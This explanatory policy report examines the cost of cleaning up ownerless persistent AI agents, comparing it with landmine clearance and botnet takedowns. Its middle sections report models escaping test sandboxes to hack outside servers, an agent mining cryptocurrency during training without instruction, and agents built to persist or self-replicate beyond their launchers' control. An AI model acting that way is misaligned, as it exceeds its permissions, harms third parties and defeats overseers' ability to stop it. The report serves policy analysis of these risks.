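# Who pays to clean up persistent autonomous agents left running

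## What persistent agents are and how they come to have no one in charge

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It can browse websites, write and run code, send messages and pay for services, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Most agents stop when the task is over or when the person running them stops paying. A persistent agent keeps running for long periods without a person restarting, funding or directing it. A persistent agent is ownerless if no identifiable person or firm controls it or is accountable for it.

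Cleaning up an ownerless agent means finding it, tracing who is responsible, removing every copy and checking that none is left. The launcher, meaning the person or firm that set the agent running, may never pay for any of this. Economists call a cost that one party creates and others bear an externality, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. Governments can tackle an externality ex ante (before the harm, with permits, design rules or a deposit) or ex post (after it, with damages or orders to repay the cost). Ex post rules work only if there is somebody to sue, so their usefulness depends a good deal on how an agent comes to have no one in charge.

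### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the extreme case. A self-sovereign agent, in their sense, can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan, decide and act online without people taking part in keeping it going. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
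- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to do without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or restart elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

"Persistence" has a stricter meaning here than in "persistent agent". An agent may keep running on one server for three years because nobody remembers it, but anyone with access to the server can shut it down.

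No known system has all four properties, and Qu and colleagues arrange agents on a scale according to how many they have.

| Level | What the agent has | Who pays | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Tools, and long tasks under supervision | A human sponsor | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Its own money, with income that covers costs | The agent, from earnings | Closing the one host or account it depends on |
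| 3. Replicating | Copies running in several places | The agent and its copies | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | The ability to revise its own methods as well | The agent and its copies | Nothing that any one party controls |

An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets the break-even condition, which means its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost.

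$$E(R) \ge M + T + H + F + W$$

Here E(R) is expected revenue, and the terms on the right are the costs of running the model (M), outside tools (T), rented computers and storage (H), transaction fees (F) and failed attempts (W). W is easy to overlook and can be large, because an agent pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Money alone does not make an agent hard to stop. A well-funded Level 2 agent can still stop running as soon as its host closes the account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, criticizes companies that market cryptocurrency wallets as a source of autonomy for agents, because whoever operates the servers or the model can still shut the agents down.

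From Level 3 on, switching off one account is no longer enough, because the agent survives as long as new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down. A host that closes an account removes only the copy running there, and other hosts still have to remove theirs.

### Whether an agent can pay its way

Qu and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that agents could yet earn a steady income. Their main evidence was the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5%, but by July 2026 the top score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Because scores have risen so quickly, it is safer to treat 15.8% as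 a minimum for late 2026.

The agents' success rate has risen sixfold, but their profit has not, because they also spend more. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The average project had paid its human freelancer $632.60. An agent that earned that amount on 15.8% of its attempts, Fable 5's success rate, and nothing on the rest would take in about $100 per attempt, or two thirds of the spending limit. At the original 2.5% success rate, an agent would take in about $16 per attempt, just over half of its $30 limit. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 8.3%, would take in about $53, slightly more than its $50 limit.

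These figures are crude. The real cost is lower, because most projects finished under the limit, but the sum leaves out platform commissions and the work of finding clients, and a few expensive jobs raise the average. The median project paid $200, and at that price Fable 5 would earn about $32 an attempt. An agent that took freelance jobs at random in mid-2026 would probably have roughly broken even or lost money.

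But an agent need not take jobs at random. Qu and colleagues point out that it only has to be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose maker puts the running cost at roughly a dollar an hour, or about $168 for a week of continuous operation. The two figures belong to different systems and come from a LinkedIn post and a vendor's own page, so they aren't strong evidence. Still, a cheap agent doing low-grade work is not far from covering its own costs.

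### Forgotten and orphaned agents

Agents lose their owners in four ways. Whoever launched an agent can forget about it. An owner can die, lose the keys or go bankrupt. Someone can release an agent on purpose, or an agent can escape from a developer's tests.

An agent can end up with no one in charge because people forget about it. Suppose a language model reads a department's inbox and decides whom to answer and what to promise them, and it keeps running after the department is closed. It barely qualifies as a persistent agent. A scheduled script that emails a sales report to the same department every Monday would not qualify, even if it ran unattended for years, because it makes no choices. The company still pays for the forgotten agent, though no one has decided that it should. The agent is at Level 1, and an administrator who comes across it can shut it down in a minute. It still has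 an owner while the host has an account holder's name on file, and becomes ownerless when that name no longer leads to anyone. Qu and colleagues mention an operator who "loses interest" but don't develop the idea. Forgotten agents have received much less attention than more dramatic kinds, though they may well be the most common.

An agent that runs on a credit card is an easier case, because when the card expires, the host suspends the account and the agent stops. The first part of the cleanup then happens at no cost. Language models, unlike most software, cost a significant amount to run, and in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on self-sovereign AI, Dean Ball calls that cost the only limit on the spread of agents that is intrinsic to the technology. An agent that stops when the card lapses was never persistent, whereas one that keeps paying for its hosting from its own income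 has reached Level 2.

The self-funding trading agent whose owner has died is a harder case. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) call such agents "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals whose descendants live outside human control. They mean agents that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly and no single party can alter. The owner may die, lose the cryptographic keys that give access to the agent, or belong to an online collective whose members drift away. Nothing on the ledger records the change, and the agent keeps trading and making payments from its wallet.

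Nobody now does the monitoring and correcting that the owner once did without much thought, so changes in the agent's behaviour go unnoticed and uncorrected. Meanwhile, its market keeps rewarding whatever brings in money. Hu and Fangting argue that, over time, the owner's original objective no longer describes what the agent does, and the only behaviour left is whatever brings in enough money to keep it running. An agent that runs out of money freezes, but anyone who sends it funds, even decades later, can restart it. This makes cleanup harder, because an agent that has stopped still has to be removed.

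The dead trader's heirs may inherit the agent along with the house, so on paper it may still have an owner, but they cannot control it without the keys. If it runs on an ordinary rented server, the family or a court can approach the hosting company, and a Level 2 agent stops when the host acts. Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, "and no address to serve them to", which only applies where no host can stop the agent alone. A liquidator likewise cannot control a bankrupt firm's agent without knowing that it exists and being able to reach its keys.

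Hu and Fangting are writing speculative design, a genre that invents artefacts from a possible future. Theirs is a technical standard dated 2035 that would require every persistent agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They describe no real agent that has gone feral, but their comparison with animal law is useful. The owner of a domestic animal is liable for the damage it does, whereas damage by feral animals is an externality for which nobody is legally at fault, and the public bears the cost.

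### Agents released on purpose

Deliberate release is the best documented, because the people who do it tend to want an audience. Truth Terminal began as a performance-art project by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey. It ran an account on the social network X, where it asked for money and got $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. GOAT, a cryptocurrency linked to it, later reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says the agent issued the coin, but *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) credits the agent's supporters. This matters for the break-even condition, because an agent whose fans raise money for it has not shown that it can support itself. In either case, Truth Terminal has a known creator, so it is not ownerless.

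Spore.fun is the closest thing to an observed population of self-funding agents. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, a company that rents out secure computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. Each agent first issued its own "meme coin", a token with no purpose beyond trading, and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, the rules required it to delete itself. The agents ran inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

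Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months in their 2025 field study, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing the tokens on the blockchain and interviewing two of the core developers. The agents raised money, covered their own costs and created new agents without a person triggering each one. The original agent created two, named Adam and Eve, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were gone and only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

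The agents' surroundings did much of the damage. Automated traders watched the wallets that paid for new launches, bought up each new coin in its first moments and left nothing for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to keep the experiment alive, even though its slogan was that only AI may create AI. Trolls found that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. After only two weeks of separate conversations, Adam and Eve, which had identical code, were posting quite different views on how their offspring should work. This is the best evidence there is for the drift that Hu and Fangting predict, but it covers only what the agents posted, and Hu and Rong attribute the split to differing memories and chance, not intent.

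The 2025 field study of Spore.fun, which draws on the developers' own account, reports that they kept a kill switch and could end any agent at will. On this evidence, two other papers are wrong about who could stop the agents. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that even the deployer cannot unilaterally control or terminate them, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another work of speculative design, cites the experiment as a case in which no human could stop them. X could also limit or suspend the accounts through which the agents found their buyers. Spore.fun's agents were therefore persistent but had somebody in charge, unless the developers have since given up the switch.

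*Sovereign Agents* argues that control over an agent is a matter of degree, depending on how far the underlying systems resist intervention, and that responsibility is diluted as it spreads across designers, infrastructure providers and investors. The agent tee_hee_he was partly outside its developers' control. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) reports that its account passwords and wallet keys stayed inside a sealed chip and that no developer could act as the agent during its run. But its developers had built in a timed window for recovering the credentials.

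Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, a few of them wealthy, who plan to go further and release swarms of self-sovereign agents, as performance art or because they are convinced that mere computation cannot be dangerous. Researchers also have scientific reasons. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenLife* that agents with memory, network access and the means to pay now make it possible to study artificial life in the open economy instead of in closed simulations.

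### Agents that escape from tests

"Escape" can refer to three events. An agent can break out of its test environment and reach the internet, it can break into someone else's computers, or it can escape fully. In a full escape, the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, run on machines that its developer does not control. Only a full escape leaves the developer unable to switch the agent off.

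The first two happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that models had escaped during internal cybersecurity tests and hacked outside companies' servers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) adds models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, though that entry is a machine-written summary and deserves less weight. In the OpenAI case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, the model weights never left OpenAI's machines, and the victims knew whom to contact. The agents did not try to copy themselves or find other computers to run on, so Ball describes them as rogue but not sovereign.

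An episode at a research lab affiliated with Alibaba came closer to resource autonomy. Meyer's *When AI Goes Rogue* reports that an agent model named ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. Security alerts revealed the activity, and the lab's engineers at first suspected a human intruder. Here too, the developer was present to deal with it.

### The position in late 2026

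There is little evidence of agents above Level 1. Spore.fun's original agent reached Level 2 by covering its own computing costs, with money from speculators. Its descendants resembled Level 3 agents, but they depended on a single company's network and a single popular kind of token, and they disappeared faster than new ones arrived, so they did not meet the definition of that level. Nobody has documented an agent at Level 4. Qu and colleagues attribute the "current absence of fully self-sovereign agents" partly to costs that can exceed revenue, and partly to agents' difficulty in staying reliable over long tasks and modifying themselves without breaking what already works. The feral agent and the full escape also remain projections, and the forgotten agent is an inference from how people treat other software.

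Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents in the near term. They think control by cloud providers and governments will affect how many there are but won't prevent them altogether. Ball considers their arrival inevitable but is far less sure how many there will be, because few will exist if operating independently is unprofitable. Qu and colleagues would not be much reassured by a small number, because early botnets, which are networks of computers hijacked by criminals, also looked like a fringe problem.

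## Why removing an agent costs more than launching it

Even a few ownerless agents could be expensive to clean up, because whoever does the work has to search many places that contain no agent. The hardest cases are still projections, so there are no actual costs to examine. The best-studied comparison is landmines, which are cheap to lay and stay dangerous after the people who laid them have gone. Clearance organizations have recorded for decades what it costs to find them.

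### The price of a mine

People often say that a land mine costs about $3 to make and $300 to $1,000 to remove. The figures come from United Nations statements in the mid-1990s, and people who repeat them seldom say where or how they were measured.

These figures roughly match the costs implied by the large clearance programmes of the 1990s. Clearing 728 square kilometres of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War cost $700 million, according to Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999). There turned out to be about 1.7 million mines, so each cost a little over $400 to clear. *The Socio-Economic Impact of Mine Action in Afghanistan* (Byrd and Gildestad, 2001) puts the cost of clearance there at $0.77 per square metre. The national programme had by then removed 220,000 mines from 221 square kilometres, at about $770 a mine.

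These averages are no use for predicting a bill. Before the clearance, the estimate for Kuwait was 7 million mines. If that had been right, the same $700 million would have come to $100 a mine. The deminers would have had more mines to destroy, but they would have searched the same 728 square kilometres.

The estimate for Egypt fell even further, from 23 million mines to about 2 million, after a survey found that officials had apparently counted every kind of munition as a mine. At $300 a mine, the correction would have cut the expected bill from $6.9 billion to $600 million, even though the area to be searched would have stayed the same.

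### Paying to search empty ground

Laying mines takes very little work. An aircraft or a mortar can scatter them over a large area in minutes (French, 2006, *The business of land-mine clearing*). To find them by hand, a deminer works along a lane one metre wide, feeling for tripwires with a stiff piece of wire, cutting back the vegetation and passing a metal detector over the ground. Where scrap metal sets off too many false alarms, the deminer pushes a prod into the soil every five centimetres across the lane, moves forward two and a half centimetres and repeats the process. Advancing one metre this way takes about 800 pushes.

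*Operational Efficiency in Mine Action* (2023), a study by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, gives detailed cost data for clearance between 2015 and 2019. The most common pace was 20 to 25 square metres per deminer per day. Its count of "items" includes shells and cluster bomblets as well as mines.

| Country | Cost per m² cleared | m² cleared per item found | Cost per item found |
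|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | $3.65 | 76 | $274 |
| Cambodia | $0.37 | 1,830 | $678 |
| Lebanon | $10.65 | 252 | $2,204 |
| Croatia | $1.23 | 10,897 | $13,450 |
| Average across countries | $4.02 | 1,795 | $3,427 |

Clearing a square metre costs three times as much in Sri Lanka as in Croatia, but finding an item costs 49 times as much in Croatia, because deminers there cover over 140 times as much ground per item. The figures don't always multiply exactly, because the columns draw on partly different data and the last row averages each column separately.

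Much of the ground that deminers clear contains no mines. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) identified at least 4,000 sites that teams had released mainly by clearing them, and the teams found nothing at 26% of these sites. In Afghanistan in 2019, teams cleared 30 areas of more than a square kilometre each without finding a mine. Fighters there had laid anti-vehicle mines thinly across wide plains to hinder tanks, and between 2009 and 2019 deminers cleared about 71,700 square metres for every anti-vehicle mine they found, compared with 2,700 for every antipersonnel mine.

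In an older and more extreme case, all 10,000 inhabitants of a village in Mozambique had left because they believed it was mined. Landmine Monitor reported in 1999 that deminers worked there for three months in 1996 and found four mines. At $1,000 a mine, the job should have cost $4,000. In Cambodia, one of the cheapest countries in the GICHD study, a demining team's wages are nearly $3,300 a month, and three months at that rate would come to nearly $9,900.

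More recent totals show a similar pattern. Teams worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), the charity Mines Advisory Group's summary of an annual survey. That is about 1,410 square metres per mine. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the area. At the prices GICHD recorded for those three countries, $0.37 to $1.32 per square metre, finding a mine cost between $520 and $1,860. At the average price for all countries, it cost about $5,700.

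Funding figures offer a rough check on the old range of $300 to $1,000 a mine. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports $571.3 million in international spending on clearance in 2024 and at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines destroyed by members of the Mine Ban Treaty, or about $5,400 a mine. That is probably too high, because the money also paid for clearing other explosives and for work outside the treaty's members, although it leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves. The old range still fits places that are cheap to work in or densely mined, but it is too low for many others.

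Deminers often do most of their searching in different places from where they find most of the mines. Zimbabwe, Thailand and Sri Lanka together accounted for half of the 131,190 antipersonnel mines destroyed worldwide in 2024, according to MAG's *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025). Four other countries did 81% of the clearance.

The cheapest way to deal with empty ground is to show that it is empty without searching it. Members of the treaty released 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, 80% of it through non-technical survey, in which investigators study records and interview local people instead of sweeping the ground. This is largely why GICHD's average cost is $1.23 per square metre for land released by any method, compared with $4.02 for land that teams cleared.

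Such surveys depend on information that doesn't last. Many minefields in Lebanon have maps, but in Cambodia the armies re-laid mines several times without usable records, and the villagers who remember the locations are growing old or have moved away. Donors can also discourage surveys by paying contractors for each square metre cleared, which gives them little reason to find out first whether any mines are there.

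### Whether clearance pays

Spending thousands of dollars to find a $3 landmine can be worthwhile if the land is valuable or the mine would otherwise kill someone. But most early cost-benefit studies concluded that clearing mines was not worth the cost. Harris estimated in 2000 that removing Cambodia's mines would bring benefits worth 2% of the cost, and Elliot and Harris put the figure for Mozambique at 10% (Marsh 2005, *How Can Economists Help Clear Landmines and Unexploded Ordnance?*).

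Those studies valued a life at the earnings lost when someone dies, which makes a poor farmer's life worth very little. Gibson and colleagues instead asked villagers in a part of north-east Thailand where mines were a danger to choose between two places to live that differed in income and risk of death. Their answers implied a "value of a statistical life" of $250,000, about forty times a villager's lifetime earnings of $6,160. When Marsh applies this value to Harris's data, the benefits for Cambodia rise to around 36% of the cost.

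This is still a loss, though a much smaller one. The estimate is based on answers to hypothetical questions and applies a Thai figure to a poorer country, so it could well overstate the benefit of clearance.

Byrd and Gildestad reached the opposite result for Afghanistan. They estimated the benefits at 220% of the costs (a net benefit-cost ratio of 1.2), compared with 2% or 36% for Cambodia. The benefits were still 160% of the costs when they left out the gain in human welfare from fewer accidents and halved the estimated number of accidents. Most of the return therefore came from putting land, water and roads back into use.

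Price explains part of the contrast. The Afghan programme paid $0.77 per square metre, partly because dogs did about half of the work, while Marsh reports that the cost elsewhere often reached $10. The choice of land probably explains more. Harris considered the value of clearing mines from all of Cambodia, while the Afghan programme gave priority to land that people would use at once. In the Afghan programme, clearing roads and irrigation systems brought the highest returns, since one cleared canal can water many fields, and clearing grazing land brought the lowest.

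Later work on Mozambique supports this reading. In *Landmines and Spatial Development* (2018), Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compared the dates of clearance with satellite images of night-time lights, a common stand-in for economic activity. Activity rose strongly where deminers had cleared transport routes and trading centres, but only weakly in thinly populated countryside. Places that had never had mines also gained, because clearance reopened the roads that connected them to markets. The three economists calculate that the country would have gained considerably more if someone had coordinated the work and started with the main transport routes.

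The economic case is thus much stronger for clearing what matters most than for clearing everything. But the Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to destroy every antipersonnel mine in the mined areas they control, within ten years of joining unless they get an extension. Of the 32 members that still have a deadline, 26 have been working on clearance for 20 years or more. Marsh sets out an alternative standard, under which clearance would stop once the same money could save more lives another way.

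Full clearance gives people good reason to believe that no danger is left. Four landmines kept 10,000 people out of their village, and they would not have returned if only three had been removed. Similarly, a hospital that has found one unexplained agent on its network may not trust its systems again until someone has checked all of them.

Where confidence matters less, the people cleaning up after an agent could follow the Afghan example and start with hospitals, payment systems and power companies. They could remove an idle agent on a forgotten test server later, or leave it there permanently.

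### A cleanup bill for agents

The cost of cleaning up an agent (C) has four parts:

$$C = S + A + R + V$$

The cost of cleaning up an agent covers searching for it, tracing who launched it, removing it and verifying the removal. The search cost depends on how many places the agent might be, while the removal cost depends on how many places it actually is. There can be thousands of times more places to search than places that contain the agent.

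In this invented example, somebody launches an agent for $200, and 40 copies of it end up somewhere among 100,000 servers. Inspecting a server costs $5, removing a copy costs $500, and the inspectors recheck 10% of the servers at the end.

| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 100,000 servers × $5 | $500,000 |
| Attribution | Set at zero | $0 |
| Removal | 40 copies × $500 | $20,000 |
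| Verification | 10,000 servers × $5 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$570,000** |

The cleanup costs 2,850 times as much as the launch. Search and verification make up more than 96% of the cleanup cost, and inspectors check 2,500 servers for every copy they find. The average price of $14,250 per copy is as misleading as the price per mine, because the total would still be $550,500 if there were only one copy.

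Changing one assumption at a time shows what the bill depends on.

| Change to the example | Total | Multiple of launch cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $570,000 | 2,850 |
| One copy instead of 40 | $550,500 | 2,753 |
| Search narrowed to 5,000 servers | $47,500 | 238 |
| Inspection at 5 cents a server | $25,500 | 128 |
| All servers rechecked | $1,020,000 | 5,100 |
| 1% of clean servers wrongly flagged in the search, at $500 each to examine | $1,070,000 | 5,350 |

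Investigators can use payment records, account details and network logs to narrow the search for servers running an agent, much as a non-technical survey uses minefield maps and villagers' memories to narrow the search for mines. Hosts routinely delete old logs, so a late search is likely to cost more than an early one.

The example assumes that attribution costs nothing, which keeps the sum simple but is unrealistic. Tracing a launcher can take court orders and help from companies abroad, and every $10,000 spent on it adds 50 times the launch cost to the bill. That spending may pay for itself, however, if the launcher can say where the copies went. Here, information that narrows the search to 5,000 servers saves $522,500, so attribution would be worth paying for even if nobody meant to sue.

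Rechecking a random 10% of the servers gives little assurance, because if the inspectors missed one copy of the agent, the recheck has at most a one in ten chance of finding it. Mine clearance has the same difficulty. The United Nations standard in the 1990s was to remove 99.6% of mines, and humanitarian deminers rejected it because it leaves four behind for every thousand.

In demining, someone must also be willing to declare the land safe. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) asked 39 demining organizations about liability for explosives found later on land declared safe, and only five said their country had clear rules and applied them. GICHD found no convincing evidence that this uncertainty makes people search more land than they need to, though it had answers from only a couple of organizations per country.

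### When copies appear faster than hosts remove them

The example treats the 40 copies as if they were mines, which stay where they are until somebody finds them. An agent that can copy itself may start again on a server that the inspectors have already checked. It persists if new copies start faster than defenders remove them, a condition that Qu and colleagues write in terms of two rates:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

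To see how this affects the cost in the invented example, suppose the inspectors check 10,000 servers a week for $50,000 and so return to each server every ten weeks. A new copy on a randomly chosen server then runs for an average of five weeks before an inspector reaches it. If each copy starts fewer than one further copy in that time, on average, the copies die out, but if it starts more than one, their number tends to grow even though the inspectors remove every copy they find.

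Even a moderate rate of copying makes the cleanup much more expensive. If each copy starts a new one every ten weeks, every two copies leave one successor on average, and the inspectors will have to remove about 80 copies in total. The extra removals add only $20,000, but the inspectors will probably need two or three sweeps of all 100,000 servers instead of one, at $500,000 each.

If each copy starts a new one every week, the inspectors have to reach each copy in less than a week on average. This means completing a sweep in under two weeks, which costs more than $250,000 a week. A defender who can afford only $100,000 a week will never finish the cleanup, even slowly, because the copies multiply faster than the inspectors can remove them.

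These calculations assume that inspectors never miss a copy and that nothing else limits copying. In practice, a lack of money usually limits it too, and a copy that stops because it can't pay for its server counts as a takedown, even though nobody had to find it. All thirteen descendants in the Spore.fun experiment disappeared without any cleanup campaign. An agent is dangerous when its copies earn enough to pay for their own replacements.

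Deminers face a milder form of the race, because armies and armed groups keep laying mines while they work. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the area cleared or released as safe fell in 2025, while the growing use of improvised mines added to land that was already densely mined. But mines spread only as fast as people lay them, and a mine left in a remote pasture does not multiply.

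Clearing only the most important systems is harder to justify when an agent copies itself quickly, because one copy on an unimportant server can restart the whole population, including on the hospital and bank systems that the inspectors cleaned first. Partial cleanup makes sense for agents that don't spread, such as a forgotten inbox assistant or a trading agent on a single rented server. When agents copy themselves faster than anyone removes them, partial cleanup reduces their number only temporarily.

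### Where the comparison with mines fails

The comparison with mines may understate the cost of cleaning up agents, because agents can move, multiply and earn money. But it overstates the cost of searching for them. A deminer covers 20 to 25 square metres a day and cannot go much faster without risking an explosion, while a program can inspect thousands of servers in a day. Copies of one agent are also likely to share features, so a test that recognizes one copy may recognize most of the others. If inspection costs 5 cents a server, the bill in the example falls by more than 95%, and removal becomes the largest item.

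Whether inspection can become that cheap depends more on access than on computing. The 100,000 servers belong to many different hosts, and somebody has to persuade each one to run the check, read the result and act on it. A large cloud company could check all its own machines with one instruction, but a small business with a single server might need a technician to visit, which would cost more than $5.

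False alarms would also limit the savings. Deminers waste much of their time on nails and shell fragments, and servers run many legitimate automated programs, including agents that someone owns and uses. Removing one of these by mistake does harm, so a person may have to check each doubtful case. In the example, wrongly flagging one clean server in a hundred nearly doubles the cleanup bill. Better detection would reduce false alarms, and so would building agents to be easy to recognize, just as treaty rules require certain mines to be detectable.

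AI may make searching cheaper as well, since a model that can run an agent can also read logs and sort real alarms from false ones. But the same progress makes agents cheaper to launch. If the launch and the inspections in the example each cost a tenth as much, while removal still costs $500 a copy, the cleanup bill falls from $570,000 to $75,000 and the launch cost falls to $20. Cleanup then costs 3,750 times as much as the launch, up from 2,850 times.

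The ratio of cleanup cost to launch cost can therefore rise even as the cost of each cleanup falls. The fall to $75,000 is good news for whoever has to pay for a cleanup, but the ratio indicates how much damage a launcher with little money can do. Somebody with $2,000 could launch ten such agents at the old price and a hundred at the new one. If each agent needed its own search, the total cleanup cost would rise from $5.7 million to $7.5 million.

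## Who has paid to clean up software so far

When no special rule sets who pays for a cleanup, the owners of the affected computers pay most of the cost. The best evidence comes from botnets, which run on thousands or millions of computers without the owners' knowledge.

Defenders can also keep a running count of the machines still infected by a botnet, which they can't do with the mines left in a minefield. The malicious program on each machine regularly contacts certain internet addresses for instructions. If defenders take over those addresses, which is known as sinkholing, their servers record every infected machine that contacts them. The count is imprecise because one machine can appear under several IP addresses, but researchers can follow it for years.

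### Conficker after its owners left

Conficker, a program that copied itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had just released a patch for the weakness it exploited, but in January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the patch. Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics and the organizations that run internet domain names formed a working group, which seized or blocked the addresses that Conficker's launchers needed to control it. Apart from two lapses in March 2009, the group kept the launchers out, and they eventually abandoned Conficker, leaving it ownerless on millions of machines.

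*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked infections using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. In a typical country, infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, well over a year after the launchers had lost control. The number then fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in slow ones and by over 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. At the median rate, the number halves about every 18 months, so going from a million machines to a thousand would take almost 15 years.

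Several governments and industry groups had set up national programmes to speed up cleanup. Germany's, which the government partly funded, identified infected customers, alerted them through their internet providers and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also had programmes. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had programmes with the rest of their sample of 62 and found no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. For the rate of decline, the p-value was 0.54, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

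With so few countries running programmes, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. Also, the German centre opened only in 2010, and its staff said much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier. But if a programme had doubled the speed of cleanup, the comparison would probably have shown it.

Internet providers may have been the weakest part of the cleanup effort. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers received the Conficker data. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some ignored it because contacting customers costs money and nobody controlled the botnet any more. That would have made sense for the providers, but the infected machines remained open to other attackers. About 15% of the internet addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% in a stricter day-by-day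 comparison.

In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so owners of infected computers were less likely than the average user to buy a new one. Infections peaked 5.5 times as high in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little, other things being equal. People with pirated copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates, the one form of cleanup that requires nothing from the owner.

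Nobody has a total for what Conficker cost. The working group's members contributed their staff's time, and Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information about who launched the botnet. Close to a million people paid $50 to $100 each for fake antivirus software that it had put on their machines. Some of the people behind Conficker profited from this $72 million fraud. In 2011 police arrested several people linked to the fraud.

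### Cutting off the customer

Besides sending advice, internet providers can quarantine a customer whose device is infected, which is also called putting them in a walled garden. The provider restricts the customer's connection and shows a page explaining what is wrong and how to fix it. Normal service returns once the customer has fixed the problem.

Dutch researchers studied 220 customers of one internet provider whose cameras, video recorders and other household devices were infected with Mirai, a program that recruits such devices into botnets. The study combined observation with a trial that randomly assigned customers to quarantine, an email or no notice. Quarantine cleaned up 92% of infections within 14 days. Email had no observable effect compared with no notice.

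Between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who received no notice, so quarantine accounts for only 18 to 34 percentage points of the 92%. Mirai sits in a device's temporary memory, and restarting the device removes it. In a related trial with 177 customers, only 24% of those notified carried out all five recommended steps, though 92% took some action.

The wording of the notice also mattered. In another Dutch trial, quarantine with the provider's old notice did no measurably better than sending no notice, while a rewritten notice shortened infections. Quarantine seems to work by getting people to read the instructions, so it helps less when the instructions are bad.

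Under quarantine, the provider pays the staff who run the system and answer complaints, while the customer loses time and their internet connection. Neither can easily recover anything from the launcher. The arrangement works because the provider has a contract with the customer and controls the connection the customer wants back. A cloud company has similar power over an account that runs an agent. But the Mirai results probably overstate how well quarantine would work on persistent agents, which, unlike Mirai, may start again when the machine restarts.

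### Removal by court order

Police can also remove a program directly from infected computers. Emotet was a botnet whose operators broke into companies and sold the access to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, took control of its servers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers and put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. German federal police prepared a replacement file that cut the computers off from the criminals and then uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. The file did not remove other malware installed through Emotet, so owners still had to check their own systems.

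PlugX is spying software, and the US Justice Department says that China's government paid a hacking group to develop this version. By 2023 the group had abandoned one self-spreading variant. Sekoia, a French security firm, paid $7 to take over the single internet address that controlled it and found 90,000 to 100,000 addresses connecting every day. Sekoia could have sent all of those machines a command to delete PlugX, but sending commands to strangers' computers could break the law, so it offered the method to national authorities instead.

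French police began removing PlugX in July 2024. The FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It first checked that the deletion command would not damage anything else, and later notified the owners through their internet providers.

Sending the command cost almost nothing, so most of the effort went into getting permission. Requiring police to get permission is reasonable, because a faulty command could break thousands of machines whose owners never agreed to the risk. But a US warrant does not authorize the FBI to clean machines in other countries, and cleaning up a botnet spread over 100 countries takes many separate decisions. Taxpayers funded both operations, and Sekoia contributed its staff's work on PlugX. Neither operation has a published total cost.

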